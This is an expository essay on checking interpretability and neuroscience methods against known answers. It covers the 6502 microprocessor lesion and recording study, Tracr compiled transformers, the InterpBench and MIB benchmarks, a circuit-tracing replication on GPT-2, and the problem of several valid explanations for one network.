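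The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical chip. The Visual6502 team photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) and their connections, which made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to this simulation. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulated chip ran ten seconds of each game without a player.

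A student of electrical engineering would describe the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. These parts are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead to this description.

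They first lesioned each transistor by forcing it permanently on. A game counted as lost if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) No transistor is specific to a game, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not evidence of a Donkey Kong module. Transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, and the three games happen to depend on different ones while starting up. The lesions also left transistors stuck on rather than removing them, so another kind of lesion might have given a different list.

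The wiring analysis reused a result from Jonas and Kording (2015), *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*. Their algorithm sorts cells into types by assuming that the chance of a connection depends only on the two cells' types and the distance d between them. In one version this chance is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + e^((d − μ)/λ))

where μ is the distance at which it falls to one half and λ sets how gradually it falls. If μ is 50 micrometres and λ is 10, cells 30 micrometres apart connect 88 per cent of the time, and cells 70 micrometres apart 12 per cent. The algorithm looks for the types that make the observed wiring most probable. In the mouse retina it recovered the main classes of neuron, though not the 71 finer types that anatomists had listed. In the part of the chip that holds three registers, it separated transistors that store a state from those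 that mostly invert a signal and those that connect the registers to a data line. In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this as a success. Two years later they called it "superficially impressive", because it gets nowhere near an explanation of how the processor works.

Next they recorded from the chip, counting each switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five transistors shown as examples in the paper is directly related to that brightness, and the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated 64 transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact, but the chip's very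 simple interactions also produced it.

Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching within small regions of the chip to imitate recordings that pool many neurons. The averages looked much like brain signals, with rhythms that differed between regions. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, though some neuroscientists treat such rhythms in the brain as a sign of communication between areas.

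They tested these regional signals for Granger causality to estimate which parts influence which. One signal "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to the other's past improves predictions of the other's future. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (which holds results) and that the decoders influence the status bits. But they also found apparent communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

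Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six components, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some components closely matched known signals, namely the two phases of the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The analysis had found real variables, but these variables do little to explain how the chip processes information.

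### Is the comparison fair?

Jonas and Kording accept that a processor differs from a brain and that we should be sceptical about generalising from it, but they argue that most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of element instead of hundreds, it behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can record and alter anything. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains. This argument is only partly convincing, because a method may depend on something that brains have and chips lack. For instance, tuning curves would be more informative about brains if brain areas are more modular than the chip, which Jonas and Kording concede is arguable.

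Games are also poor experimental tasks, because starting one uses a large part of the chip. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single sum, but they reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, since no task engages just one operation in a brain. Good neuroscience experiments do, however, compare closely matched conditions. Mante and colleagues, for example, changed only which evidence was relevant.

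The study tested popular methods in what Jonas and Kording call their "naïve use". It did not test combined lesions, swaps of activity or a specific hypothesis about the chip. Jonas and Kording say that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The result is therefore strong evidence against collecting data and hoping that structure will emerge, but much weaker evidence against testing a proposed algorithm.

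### Testing neuroscience's tools on networks

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a test system closer to the brain. Artificial networks consist of neuron-like units, learn difficult tasks and, like the chip, are open to any experiment. Lindsay grades the outcome of applying a tool to a network on four steps:

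1. The results are null or uninterpretable.
2. They suggest an intuition but no experiment.
3. They suggest a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the tool suggested.

For example, a network might classify handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. A variant of PCA might separate the network's activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise components should improve classification. The tool reaches the fourth step only if classification improves.

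Lindsay recommends testing tools on networks whose algorithms nobody knows, because a researcher who already knows the answer may wrongly credit the tool with finding it, and because simple test data favour tools that find simple explanations. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every failure. The proposal does not suit some tools, because most networks lack the trial-to-trial noise and rhythms that neuroscientists analyse.

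Several later studies tested methods on cases where the answer was known. Han, Poggio and Cheung replaced the brain with a known network, Avitan and Golan simulated human choices, and Zavaglia and colleagues made up deficits for stroke patients. Fakhar and Hilgetag checked the results of lesions against the wiring of a tiny network. In each study, the method tested was wrong in at least some conditions.

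### Compiling an algorithm into a transformer

Interpretability researchers can go further and set a network's weights to implement a mechanism they have chosen. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on each token separately become MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads, which select certain tokens and average a value over them. The compiler assigns each variable its own directions in the residual stream.

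One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", an MLP marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The mark and the fraction are each stored in one of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, so a researcher can check whether a probe or a patching experiment finds them.

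Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy, in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which produced some superposition but does not fill the empty parts of the network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits. They assigned each part of an algorithm to a part of a new transformer, then rewarded the transformer when interchange interventions had the effects that the algorithm predicts. The assigned parts could respond correctly to every intervention while unassigned parts also affected the output, so they added a penalty whenever an intervention on an unassigned part changed the answer. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the "Mary and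 John" circuit.

Five circuit-finding methods were tested on 16 of the networks. The score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which removes connections one after another and checks the effect, did best. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations instead of using one, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because gradients in these networks were very small. The gradients may have been small because training had continued until every swap worked.

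Even in these systems, the true circuit is slightly uncertain. Gupta and colleagues found that only parts inside the intended circuit mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but parts outside it also mattered when they used zeros instead (zero ablation). They note that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, although zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

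*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on four trained language models and one network with a planted "Mary and John" circuit. For the trained models, whose true circuits are unknown, it measured faithfulness, f. This involves replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, then calculating f from the logits in the same way as the recovery score in activation patching. The value of f is 1 if the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. *MIB* calculated f for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections. Its distance score is the area between f and 1 over that range, so 0 is best.

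| Method | Planted circuit, ranking score (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

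All the trained-model scores in the table are for the "Mary and John" task. Integrated gradients did well on both measures, but other methods did well on only one. Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Information flow routes, which look for parts whose outputs resemble the next part's input and need no intervention, ranked the planted connections well but found less faithful circuits. Faithfulness is evidently an unreliable guide to whether a method has found the true connections, although one planted circuit is a small sample. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching ranked the planted connections poorly because its slowness limited them to fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone.

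The benchmark also tests how well methods locate variables, using interchange interventions on trained models. DAS, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's ordinary units. When the variable was a city's continent in Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy across layers was 75 per cent for DAS, 68 for selected units, 64 for selected autoencoder features and 53 for swapping the entire activation.

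Nobody built these variables into the models, so a low score may mean either that the method failed to find the variable or that the model doesn't use it. For example, when Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable representing the carried one in addition problems, every method performed at chance in Gemma 2 and only slightly better in Llama.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Averaging the scores of several methods improved results, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the examples. Another team used nonlinear functions to locate variables, which raised average accuracy for the variable representing a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent.

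These gains do not show that the new methods are closer to the truth. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear functions can find variables that the model does not have, as Sutter and colleagues had proved in general. None of the new circuit-finding methods has a score on the planted circuit. One of the competition's measures, the area under f, also gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, but the best entry scored 2.43 on GPT-2. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out parts that push it away from the right answer, which makes the circuit a worse description of what the model does.

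### Circuit tracing on a task with a partly known answer

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied attribution graphs to a task that Michael Hanna and colleagues had studied in 2023, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress earlier ones.

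Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 were active at a time. The researchers used the graph for the 1711 sentence to pick the features with the greatest influence on the most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and measured how much each feature contributed to every possible answer.

The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. Several activate just before large numbers in ordinary text, and in the task they promote later years. But some of the most influential features barely depend on the starting year, and one promotes 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Others work like entries in a lookup table; one contributes only when the year is 1711. Another influential feature favours small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. One feature promotes even numbers after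 odd ones and activates in phrases such as "pros and cons".

This is a partial success. Goodfire selected features with a single prompt, and combining many prompts might have given a cleaner picture. The measurements also left out each feature's effects on later features. The 2023 account is itself incomplete, so the differences could be transcoder errors or details that the earlier study missed. Lange and colleagues built their network by hand, so its workings were known for certain. The result there was clearer and less favourable, because even a perfect transcoder skipped a step that the network takes.

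### Several explanations of one network

When researchers test a method against a known answer, they assume that there is only one right answer. Méloux and colleagues questioned this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained small networks on logical functions and listed all the possible explanations. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with algorithms and looked for matching activity in the network, several algorithms could pass the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activity.

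A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One half computes

max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

which counts the ones and corrects for the case where both are present. The other half computes

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

which checks separately for "a without b" and "b without a". The network answers "yes" if the total exceeds 0.5. Either half gives the right answer for all four inputs when the other is set to zero. A researcher who searches for the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour could report either half, and each would pass the test.

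Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer, but it can't establish whether a model looked up an answer or worked it out, because the competing explanations differ on that point.

Another possible reply is to require that an algorithm also predict new cases, as Geiger, Harding and Icard proposed. This would eliminate many rival algorithms in a large model, but it can't help with a function of two binary inputs, which has only four cases. Tiny networks may therefore make the problem look worse than it is, although larger ones also have many more candidate explanations.

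### From planted circuits to trained models

Gupta and colleagues describe their networks as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on large models. The small gradients in their networks are a reason to doubt this, since a method could fail because of an oddity of the planted network. The two benchmarks also give different results for ordinary attribution patching, which did poorly on the 16 InterpBench networks and well on Mueller's planted circuit. If a ranking of methods changes between planted networks, there is little reason to expect it to hold in a trained one.

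Success on these networks is just as hard to generalise to language models. Each InterpBench network performs one task, whereas a language model performs thousands with the same parts. Training penalised any contribution from outside the circuit, so the networks should have none of the backup heads that complicate lesions in GPT-2. Training also made the networks respond correctly to interchange interventions, which may favour methods that rely on similar swaps. Because each network is small and has one task, it has too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders.

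There is some evidence that the InterpBench networks are realistic. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks. When parts chosen by ACDC were removed, the InterpBench networks' accuracy also tracked that of normally trained networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's compiled networks did. This makes them better test cases than Tracr's networks, but these comparisons were only with other small networks trained on the same simple tasks.

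Researchers can also test a method in stages. Sun and Toneva tried their measure of shared algorithms on compiled transformers and more realistic versions of them before applying it to GPT-2 and Pythia, where they could compare the results with earlier circuit studies. For circuit-finding methods, the next stage would be networks that carry many planted circuits at once, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. Planting variables in directions that several units share would extend the test to DAS and sparse autoencoders.
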